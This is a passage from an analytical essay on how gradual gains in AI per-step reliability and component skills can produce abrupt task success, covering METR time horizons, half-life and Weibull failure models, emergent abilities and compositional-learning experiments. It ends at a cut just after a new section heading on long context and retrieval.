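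Repairing errors can create a much sharper threshold than the simple formula gives, because the repairs can also go wrong. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, and the agent notices every error but needs 50 extra steps to fix each one. If each step is 99% reliable, a repair causes half a new error on average, and the agent finishes after about 600 steps. At 97%, a repair causes one and a half new errors on average, and errors almost always accumulate faster than the agent can fix them.

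In this example, the chance of finishing rises from 10% to 90% as per-step reliability rises from 97.6% to 98.0%, or by 0.18 units of log-odds. At one unit every four months, the rate assumed for tasks with many requirements, this takes about three weeks. Adding requirements could never shorten the rise from 10% to 90% to less than a year. The example is an illustration, not an estimate for real agents. A deadline would make the threshold less sharp, because an agent just above it takes a very long time to finish, and if slips went unnoticed, the simple formula would apply again. Still, the example shows how steady improvement on single steps could produce abrupt success on whole tasks, even when no skill is missing.

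### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures how AI agents' success falls with task length on its current suite of 228 real software tasks. To set a task's length, METR times professional software engineers and averages their successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without good timings, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each agent on the tasks several times, fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and reads the 50% time horizon off the curve.

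Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a simpler curve explains the data about as well. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is the formula $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

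If a model's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%, which is fairly close given the noise. A constant failure rate fit people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long, so a constant rate would give them 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

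Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $\lambda$ sets the overall scale, and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The failure rate is constant when $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on when $k < 1$, and rises when $k > 1$. Hamilton found values of $k$ around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. As agents improved, $\lambda$ grew and $k$ hardly changed.

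The value of $k$ matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two curves give:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | Falling failure rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons of current agents, even approximately. This is a serious gap because much useful work requires 99% reliability.

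### Repeated runs of the same task

The average failure rate across a mix of tasks can fall over time even if the rate for each kind of task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The average success rate is 75% on ten-minute tasks, 52% on forty-minute tasks and 47% on eighty-minute tasks. It falls by a quarter over the first ten minutes, but by only a twelfth between forty and eighty minutes, because few of the successes beyond forty minutes are on hard tasks.

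Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty $Z$, whose distribution doesn't depend on the task's length, and assumes that the failure rate within a task follows a Weibull curve with shape $k$. A fitted shape of 0.6 across tasks is then compatible with any true $k$ of 0.6 or more, so the failure rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of mixed difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, close to what Hamilton found for real agents.

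Running the same task more than once gives the missing information. In Zhao's model, the probability of success on a task is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

If runs of the task are independent, two of them both succeed with probability $p^2$, which doubles the exponent. Multiplying the length by $2^{1/k}$ does the same, so succeeding twice on a task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally awkward task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This still holds after averaging over tasks, so an analyst can find $k$ by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two. With a constant failure rate, the second curve reaches any given success rate at half the length. If the agent either always or never solved each task, the two curves would coincide.

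The same reasoning applies to success on all of $r$ runs, which evaluators write as pass^$r$. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring four successes out of four shortened METR's 50% horizons by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average. A constant failure rate within tasks would have shortened them by a factor of four. In Zhao's model, these figures correspond to a $k$ of about 1.6, which means the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

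Zhao's reanalysis found no agent for which the data clearly showed a falling failure rate. For the five strongest agents in METR's older data release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. The newer release is less clear. Only five of its ten strongest agents had enough data for the same comparison, and three of them showed a rising rate. When Zhao instead used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, none of the ten showed a rising rate.

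The proof assumes that runs are independent, that difficulty doesn't vary systematically with length, and that nobody chose which tasks to rerun based on their outcomes. Interpreting $k$ as a change during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. These assumptions can't be tested with METR's data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The central identity can be verified in a few lines, but the statistical results need independent checking. This evidence proves neither Ord's 2026 conclusion nor its opposite.

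Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs of an agent on a task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length, as on METR's curve, and runs were independent.

If an agent attempted a task at its 50% horizon six times and each attempt were a coin toss, all six outcomes would match only 3% of the time. If instead half the tasks of that length were well within the agent's ability and half were well beyond it, the average success rate would still be 50%, but nearly every set of six would be unanimous. The high unanimity therefore suggests that many tasks are ones an agent nearly always or nearly never solves.

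Runs might also agree because they share something unrelated to skill, such as a faulty server. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no clear sign of this, although the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Difficulty thresholds can produce Ord's curve even when slips don't accumulate. If each hour of work has a 20% chance of containing a step that an agent can't do, about half of three-hour tasks and a quarter of six-hour tasks will contain no such step. An agent that never slips would still have a half-life of about three hours, and it would fail the same tasks on every rerun.

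Slips still matter. Dang and colleagues ran each task eight times, and the agent trained on 12,000 tokens solved 29 tasks at least once. It solved 12 of those only once or twice, and 6 all eight times. If its chance of success had been the average 48% on each of the 29, we would expect far less than one task with eight successes. So the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for this agent, but many are close enough to its limit that the outcome depends on chance. The agent is small, and the balance between difficulty and chance may be different for the leading systems.

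An 80% horizon could mean the task length at which an agent solves 80% of tasks, or the length at which it solves a typical task on 80% of attempts. Zhao reports that Jonas Moss modelled differences in difficulty between tasks and found that the two definitions give horizons that differ by about a factor of ten. A user with one recurring task cares about the second definition, and may learn more from ten trial runs of that task than from a published horizon.

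### The latest time horizons

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks.

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, an untested problem that could alter the trend as well.

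Horizons can also jump after only a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI agents and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The steady rise may not continue for longer tasks. If week-long and three-month tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI agents, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon from a week to three months.

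In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

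Agents' performance on everyday work may also lag behind the measured horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's clear-cut, automatically scored tasks overstate what agents can do inside companies. He finds that the length of task agents complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but we would expect such a gap if real work has requirements that METR's tasks leave out.

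### When a required reliability level makes usefulness sudden

Suppose an employer will give a hundred-step job only to a system that completes it at least 99% of the time. The system must then get each step right about 99.99% of the time. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the job about 90% of the time, so it gets none of this employer's work, while a system at 99.99% gets all of it. The employer's threshold is an entry requirement, like the road authority's minimum score for cars.

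Adoption across many employers is gradual unless they require the same reliability. Raising the success rate on a job of fixed length from 80% to 99.9% means raising the log-odds of success at each step by about 5.4. If the log-odds rise by one every four months, employers whose requirements are spread over that range would adopt the system over nearly two years. If a regulator or an insurer set the same requirement for all of them, they could adopt it at the same time.

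Checking reduces the need for high reliability. In the hundred-step job, for example, the system can be less reliable if someone can check the work after every ten steps and have it redo any faulty part until it is right.

| Per-step reliability | Success without checks | Steps needed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 167 |
| 99% | 37% | 111 |

Without checks, raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% takes the system from nearly useless to moderately useful. The system can already finish the job at 95% if there are checks, and the same improvement then saves a third of the work. Checking therefore replaces a usefulness threshold with a gradual reduction in work, provided that checking takes little effort and the system can do each part at least some of the time.

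A cruder approach is to retry the whole task until the agent succeeds. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's constant failure rate with the cost of running an agent. The cost of hiring a person grows in proportion to the task's length, but the number of attempts an agent needs doubles with each additional half-life. If one attempt costs a hundredth of a person's wage for the task, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to 6.6 half-lives long. Making attempts ten times cheaper raises this limit only to about 10 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the length of the longest task the agent can do more cheaply. The boundary between profitable and unprofitable tasks is sharp at any moment, but it moves only as fast as reliability improves.

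If an agent never solves a task, repeating it only adds cost. Retries help only with tasks near the agent's limit, and only if someone can recognise a success. The agent trained by Dang and colleagues solved about 14 tasks in an average round of attempts. A user who could check the results and allow eight attempts at each task would get 29 solved, while one who couldn't check and needed the agent to succeed on all eight could rely on it for 6. Adding a cheap, accurate check would take the second user from 6 tasks to 29 with no change in the model, so the lack of a check can itself be a bottleneck.

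Many software tasks can be checked by running tests, which the program either passes or fails. But METR's own researchers had to score the evaluations it asked models to design. In that kind of work, checking may take nearly as much work as doing the task, and a system has to become reliable before anyone can safely leave it unsupervised.

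## Whether gains in component skills carry over to combined tasks

The product formula for weakest-link tasks assumes that using several skills together takes no further ability. Suppose a model can insert an item into a list and delete one, each with 99% accuracy. If combining these operations takes no other ability, the model should complete ten in a row correctly about 90% of the time. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, it lacks an ability that neither single-operation test measures, such as keeping track of the list as it changes.

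### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The question first came up in a dispute about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that models gain certain abilities abruptly at a particular scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of these jumps.

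Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability $p^5$.

| Each token right | Exact match on five tokens |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 20% to 50% adds about 3 points to the exact-match score on a five-token answer, while raising it from 50% to 80% adds about 30. A score that gave credit for each correct token would have shown the same gain both times. The jump in exact-match score still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, since a five-digit door code with one wrong digit won't open the door, but they can use the per-token score to anticipate it.

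Some jumps remain under smoother scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer and colleagues' own figure that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in one large collection still looked emergent. Du and colleagues (2024) argued that some jumps also appear at a particular level of training loss, the average error in predicting text.

Zhao and colleagues proposed that chance in training explains many of the remaining jumps. They trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one, while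 the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The clusters also appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method can't have created them.

In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled the last layer of a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently when exam questions made up 10% of the mix. The low-scoring copies differed from the others mainly in being unable to name one of the options, so they got no marks for any knowledge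 they had.

Companies can't afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so outsiders see only one result from each distribution of possible results. A run that lands in the high cluster looks like a breakthrough even if the odds of success have been rising slowly for years. The best public model may also succeed well before a typical run would. If four companies each have an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds.

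Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a network when a capability emerges. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, though at different points in training, while some of the smaller models never did.

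The network usually learned the task between one saved copy and the next, within about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. This coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens a network draws on. One part of the network had to learn to look at the previous token and another to copy, and neither was enough alone. When the researchers transplanted the later attention patterns of up to 16 such parts into the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability, so the rest of the network had been nearly ready. This is close to a literal missing piece, although each test used a single prompt and the researchers chose the parts whose transplants helped most.

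A sudden gain in performance can follow a long build-up. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learn useful internal features before they suddenly master the whole task. It is harder to determine how many pieces were missing before the jump. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a jump on a task isn't enough to tell whether a network learned one reusable computation or learned several jointly or partially.

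### Skills that multiply and skills that add

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, offered an explanation in which the parts improve first and the combination follows. They trained an image generator to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: one starting figure and the three that differed from it in a single property. They then asked the generator to draw combinations it had never seen.

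The generator learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing in red, the more common colour. Around the 20th pass, it could use blue for unseen figures that differed from a training example in one property. Around the 40th, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the suddenness to multiplication, but their accuracy score is itself the product of three classifiers' estimates of the chance that the shape, colour and size are right. If shape and size are already perfect, the score equals the estimate for colour and rises only as fast as colour does. An average of the three would hide the bottleneck, because it would already be two thirds before the generator learned any colour. So the experiment is a good example of a weakest-link task, but the score jumped quickly because the generator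 learned the last skill quickly.

They also give a formula for the general case. Suppose a task needs $n$ separate skills, and a network that lacks a skill has a probability $q$ of learning it at each training step. Skills are independent, and the network never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \big(1-(1-q)^t\big)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$, the rise in $P$ looks like this:

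| Skills needed | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 296 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 306 |

Okawa and colleagues say that learning becomes much sharper as tasks combine more skills. In their formula, however, the rise takes slightly longer with more skills, and it looks more dramatic because the flat period before it is longer. Similarly, when many requirements depended on one shared factor, adding requirements mostly delayed success.

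Teaching a generator a missing combination later can also be difficult. In another experiment, the training pictures misleadingly linked size with shape, and the generator drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not correct this, and in some cases erased distinctions the generator had already learned.

The quantization model starts from skills that add instead of multiplying. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a long list of discrete skills, each either learned or not. They call these skills quanta. The skill in place $k$ on the list is useful for a share of text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is positive, and networks learn the most useful skills first. If each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the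 remaining avoidable loss after $n$ skills is the total share of the unlearned ones:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

The curve is smooth even though each skill is learned abruptly. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of skills removes 24% of the avoidable loss.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial example with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits had an odd or even sum. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear for real language. In Pythia models, predictions of some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on many skills.

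In the quantization model, each new skill reduces the average loss by less than the one before. This is compatible with the missing-piece argument, in which the last skill matters most, if tasks need several skills at once. Suppose each task needs ten skills chosen at random from the list. A network with 80% of the skills can do only 11% of the tasks, so the last fifth of the skills makes the other 89% possible. Suppose also that the number of training steps needed to reach a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, which is the quantization model's assumption for one kind of training. The last fifth then takes about 27% of the training, so the share of tasks the network can do rises steeply at the end but doesn't jump.

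Later research still uses the quantization model but questions parts of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to motivate a formula for training on limited data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises the most relevant objection here, that the model typically treats skills as independent contributions and leaves largely unexplored how they depend on one another and combine.

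### Training on parts and training on wholes

Experiments in 2026 directly tested whether models given the component skills could do the combined task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used problems based on five common ways of organising data in a computer, such as lists and search trees. The model makes one insertion or deletion in a single-skill problem, and must work out the final result of a series of them in a compound problem.

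One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained only on problems with a single operation, and another only on problems with a chain of operations. Both had 30 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The copy trained on single operations improved at those, but improved only slightly on chains of insertions and little or not at all on chains that mixed insertions with deletions. The copy trained on chains improved at chains and did about as well as the first copy on single operations. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on mixed chains.

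The gap was widest on a task that involved repeatedly halving a list of numbers, summarising the pieces and merging the summaries into a tree. All the copies were close to perfect at the separate operations, but as the lists grew longer, the accuracy of the copy trained on these operations quickly fell to almost zero on whole trees. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also fell steeply.

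Compounding errors could explain much of the result on trees. A tree over 20 numbers takes 97 operations, so a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes 38% of the trees, and one at 97% completes 5%. He and colleagues also gave both copies the same number of training steps, so the copy trained on compound problems practised more operations in total. The mixed chains are better evidence that something else was missing, because improvement on single operations should have produced longer correct chains but mostly didn't.

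The researchers' explanation is that a chain puts a model in situations that single-skill practice rarely covers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on single-skill problems. For each kind of situation, divide the number of times it is expected to come up in a correct chain by its share of the single-skill problems, and let $C$ be the largest of these ratios. Then

$$\Pr[\text{the chain fails}] \le C\,\varepsilon.$$

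If practice matches the chain perfectly, $C$ equals the number of steps, so with a 1% error rate, a 20-step chain fails at most 20% of the time.

Suppose a model always fails on one kind of situation, which makes up 1% of the single-skill problems but 10% of the steps in a chain. It scores 99% on single skills, so it appears to have every skill the task needs, but it fails 88% of 20-step chains. Here $C$ is 200, so the formula guarantees nothing. A small trial with software tools showed the same pattern as the main experiment, with practice on single function calls transferring poorly to requests that needed several.

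Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where reinforcement learning on the whole task was not enough either. They used arithmetic on eleven numbers that wraps around like a clock, with scrambled symbols in place of the digits. The task was to find either the result of a series of steps or, given the result, the starting number. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate worked solutions, then gave it reinforcement learning on harder problems.

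In the harder problems, the answer to one part becomes an input to the next. Some copies of the model had seen two-part examples during imitation, and others only the ordinary problems. Both groups then practised problems with three to five parts, using reinforcement learning. The copies that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, but the others didn't improve at all, although they had the sub-skills. So reinforcement learning could extend short combinations to longer ones, but it didn't teach the model to combine the sub-skills in the first place.

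Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how both findings could be right. Shin, Chen and colleagues gave a small network problems from the 2025 study that apply five operations in turn to a string of letters. The network had trained on chains of one and two operations. With reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct five-operation answer, so it never received a reward and learned nothing. After a short period of imitating composed examples, it improved steadily, even though only 77% of those examples were correct.

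On three-function Python programs, where the starting model sometimes succeeded, reinforcement learning alone reached 54.3%. When the composed examples came first, it reached 55.6% with half as much generated text. The composed examples were therefore necessary when the model never succeeded, and otherwise mainly reduced the computing power needed.

This creates another way for gradual gains to produce an abrupt one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a training run makes 19,200 attempts, as in the experiment by He and colleagues, and the task needs five operations. If the model gets each operation right 10% of the time, the run will produce about 0.2 successes on average. At 25%, it will produce about 19. A moderate improvement in the component skills can therefore determine whether the run produces any successes to reinforce, and a successful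 run could then take the model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. This calculation is an illustration, and developers can avoid the barrier by supplying examples or starting with easier problems.

### Choosing between skills

A model may also have every skill a task needs but fail to pick the right one. In the main experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, some copies of the model learned to solve every problem forwards, by applying the steps in order. Others learned to work backwards from the result, and a third group was trained equally on both methods. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for the starting number. At first, the third group chose between the methods at random.

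The table shows accuracy on problems of six to nine steps before reinforcement learning, after practice on easy problems (two to five steps), and after practice on hard problems (six to nine steps).

| Methods taught | Before | After easy practice | After hard practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

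Copies with both methods learned to match the method to the problem in about 40 training steps. The researchers call this the main source of improvement, but how much it helped depended on how good the methods already were. Before practice, the backwards method solved only 39% of the problems it suits, so choosing it correctly didn't help much. Judging by the single-method copies, always choosing the right method instead of a random one would have added about 28 points at first, and about 43 after hard practice had strengthened the backwards method. The missing-piece argument relies on better component skills raising the value of the missing ability in this way.

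### How much depends on the parts

Shin and colleagues also measured how much weakness in a component skill limits performance on combined tasks. A network with 14 million parameters learned to find routes through a single room. A program then joined its routes into answers for larger mazes, and the network trained on those answers. The process continued for 12 rounds, until the mazes had 13 rooms. A network that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on mazes of two to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9%, about 20 points lower, ended at 19.4%, more than 60 points lower.

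Multiplying the accuracies for each room explains most of this. If errors in each room were independent and accuracy stayed at its starting level, the averages would be 96% and 25%. The stronger network fell further below its predicted average than the weaker one did, which suggests that strong component skills were necessary for the combined task but not sufficient.

A whole can also have features that its parts lack. In another task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The composed examples joined two strings and gave the longer of their two runs as the answer, so the answer was never longer than both. When a run crossed the join and exceeded both by three symbols, accuracy was close to zero. By contrast, a network that learned addition from composed examples could carry digits across a join even after the researchers removed all such cases from the examples. The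 examples still included carrying within each half, so the network only had to apply a familiar operation in a new position.

### Combination as a missing piece

These experiments allow a version of the missing-piece argument that doesn't need separate modules of knowledge. A model's scores on single skills can rise together, with one dominant shared factor, while it remains poor at using the skills in sequence. The surplus is then what the model could do with these skills if it could combine them. Overlap among the skills doesn't reduce this surplus unless it also makes the model better at combining them. Benchmarks that test each skill separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

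The size of the jump this allows depends on whether combining skills is one general ability or many specific ones. With a general ability, a model could use all the component skills together as soon as it acquired that ability. If models had to learn each combination separately, the gains would come piecemeal. Shin and colleagues have evidence on this from short programs that chain text-processing commands. They first trained Qwen3.5-2B on 119 individual commands, then on chains that left out 30 of them, while continuing to train it on all 119 individually.

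On new chains of two to six commands, the model succeeded 88% of the time when every command had appeared in the training chains, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. The ability to chain commands therefore transferred in part to commands the model had never chained, but much of it remained tied to particular commands. This makes a sudden release of all a model's skills at once less likely, though a large partial release remains possible.

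These studies give only indirect evidence about frontier systems. Their largest networks have about 9 billion parameters, most of the tasks have one exactly checkable answer, and the researchers chose how to divide each task into parts. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large generative models. In several of the experiments, larger models learned the abilities earlier or more reliably, and pretraining exposes frontier models to a vast number of worked examples of combined skills. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, kept running totals for more than 2,000 steps, which required it to combine looking up numbers with adding them. A small network's trouble with five string operations therefore does not show that current systems have the same trouble.

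Harder combinations may still show the pattern. The planning experiment with Qwen3.5-27B is suggestive because the model had a full list of possible actions and still usually failed to name an action that wasn't on it. To test a frontier system properly, researchers would measure its reliability on each part of a new task, in the situations that the whole task creates, and compare the product of those reliabilities with its success rate on the whole task. A success rate far below the product would indicate that combining the skills is the bottleneck.

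The experiments also suggest that developers could often remove such a bottleneck quickly. Thirty training steps produced the gains on chains, and about 40 taught the choice between methods. A gap that closes this fast can cause a jump in performance from one model to the next. But training on whole tasks also improved the component skills, so developers have good reason to train on whole tasks from the start, which would keep the gap from growing. They can do this only if they have enough examples of the whole task and a way to score the result. They may have neither for a research project that lasts months, so a model could become very good at every part of such a project before anyone can train it on the whole.

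## Deficits that overlap does not remove

Someone who works on a project for months learns which colleague to ask and which approaches have already failed. A language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it learned in training, don't change during the project, so anything it finds out on the job has to be given back to it as text.

Overlap probably won't give models continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, because its absence comes from how developers build the systems. They train a model, fix its weights and release it. A model with more general ability makes better use of the text it receives, but its weights still don't change. Lawfare reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, describes this ability as the missing piece of AGI.

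Common benchmarks barely test lasting memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for AI agents score each task separately, so they don't measure whether an agent improves with experience. Lasting memory therefore hardly affects the scores researchers use to calculate shared factors, and a high correlation among the skills those scores measure is little evidence about lasting memory.

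### A profile with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure which human abilities AI systems still lack. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of factor analysis. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

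| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means keeping new information from recent experience. For example, a system might have to name a person it met yesterday, or produce a balance sheet in a format someone explained earlier in the week. The total score more than doubled between the two models while the storage score stayed at zero. This is the pattern that would appear if other abilities improved but couldn't be fully used until the missing one arrived.

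The profile is getting old, since the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for these two models. The zero also depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues class a long context window (the text a model can take in at once) as working memory, and they treat searching a database as a workaround. They call such substitutes "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and makes the system look more general than it is. They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, while a search tool retrieves facts without giving the system any experience. These are good reasons to score the model at zero, but an employer who wants an assistant to remember last week's meeting won't care whether the memory is in the weights or in a text file, so a forecaster needs to know how well the workarounds perform.

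Adding up the ten scores treats the abilities as compensatory. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the profile with a family of averages that allow less and less compensation:

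$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. The ordinary average has $p = 1$, the harmonic mean has $p = -1$, and the result approaches the lowest score as $p$ falls further. Averaged over $p$ from −1 to 1, GPT-5 drops from 58% (the figure in an earlier version of the definition) to 24%. Fourati then raised the storage score from 0% to 30% and found a disproportionate gain. The two ends of the range show where the gain comes from, using GPT-5's scores from the table:

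| Storage score | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 10% | 58% | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 49% |
| 100% | 67% | 55% |

Under the harmonic mean, supplying the missing ability lets the others contribute more to the overall score. Two thirds of the total gain comes from the first 10 points of storage, so a crude memory would provide most of the benefit of a perfect one. The gain would be sudden only if the crude memory arrived all at once.

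The formula produces this pattern, so the scores are not evidence that real tasks combine abilities in this way. Some of the numbers also depend heavily on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean ($p = 0$) is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth and gets 16% for GPT-5, whereas one ten-thousandth would have given 25%.

### Long context, retrieval and notes

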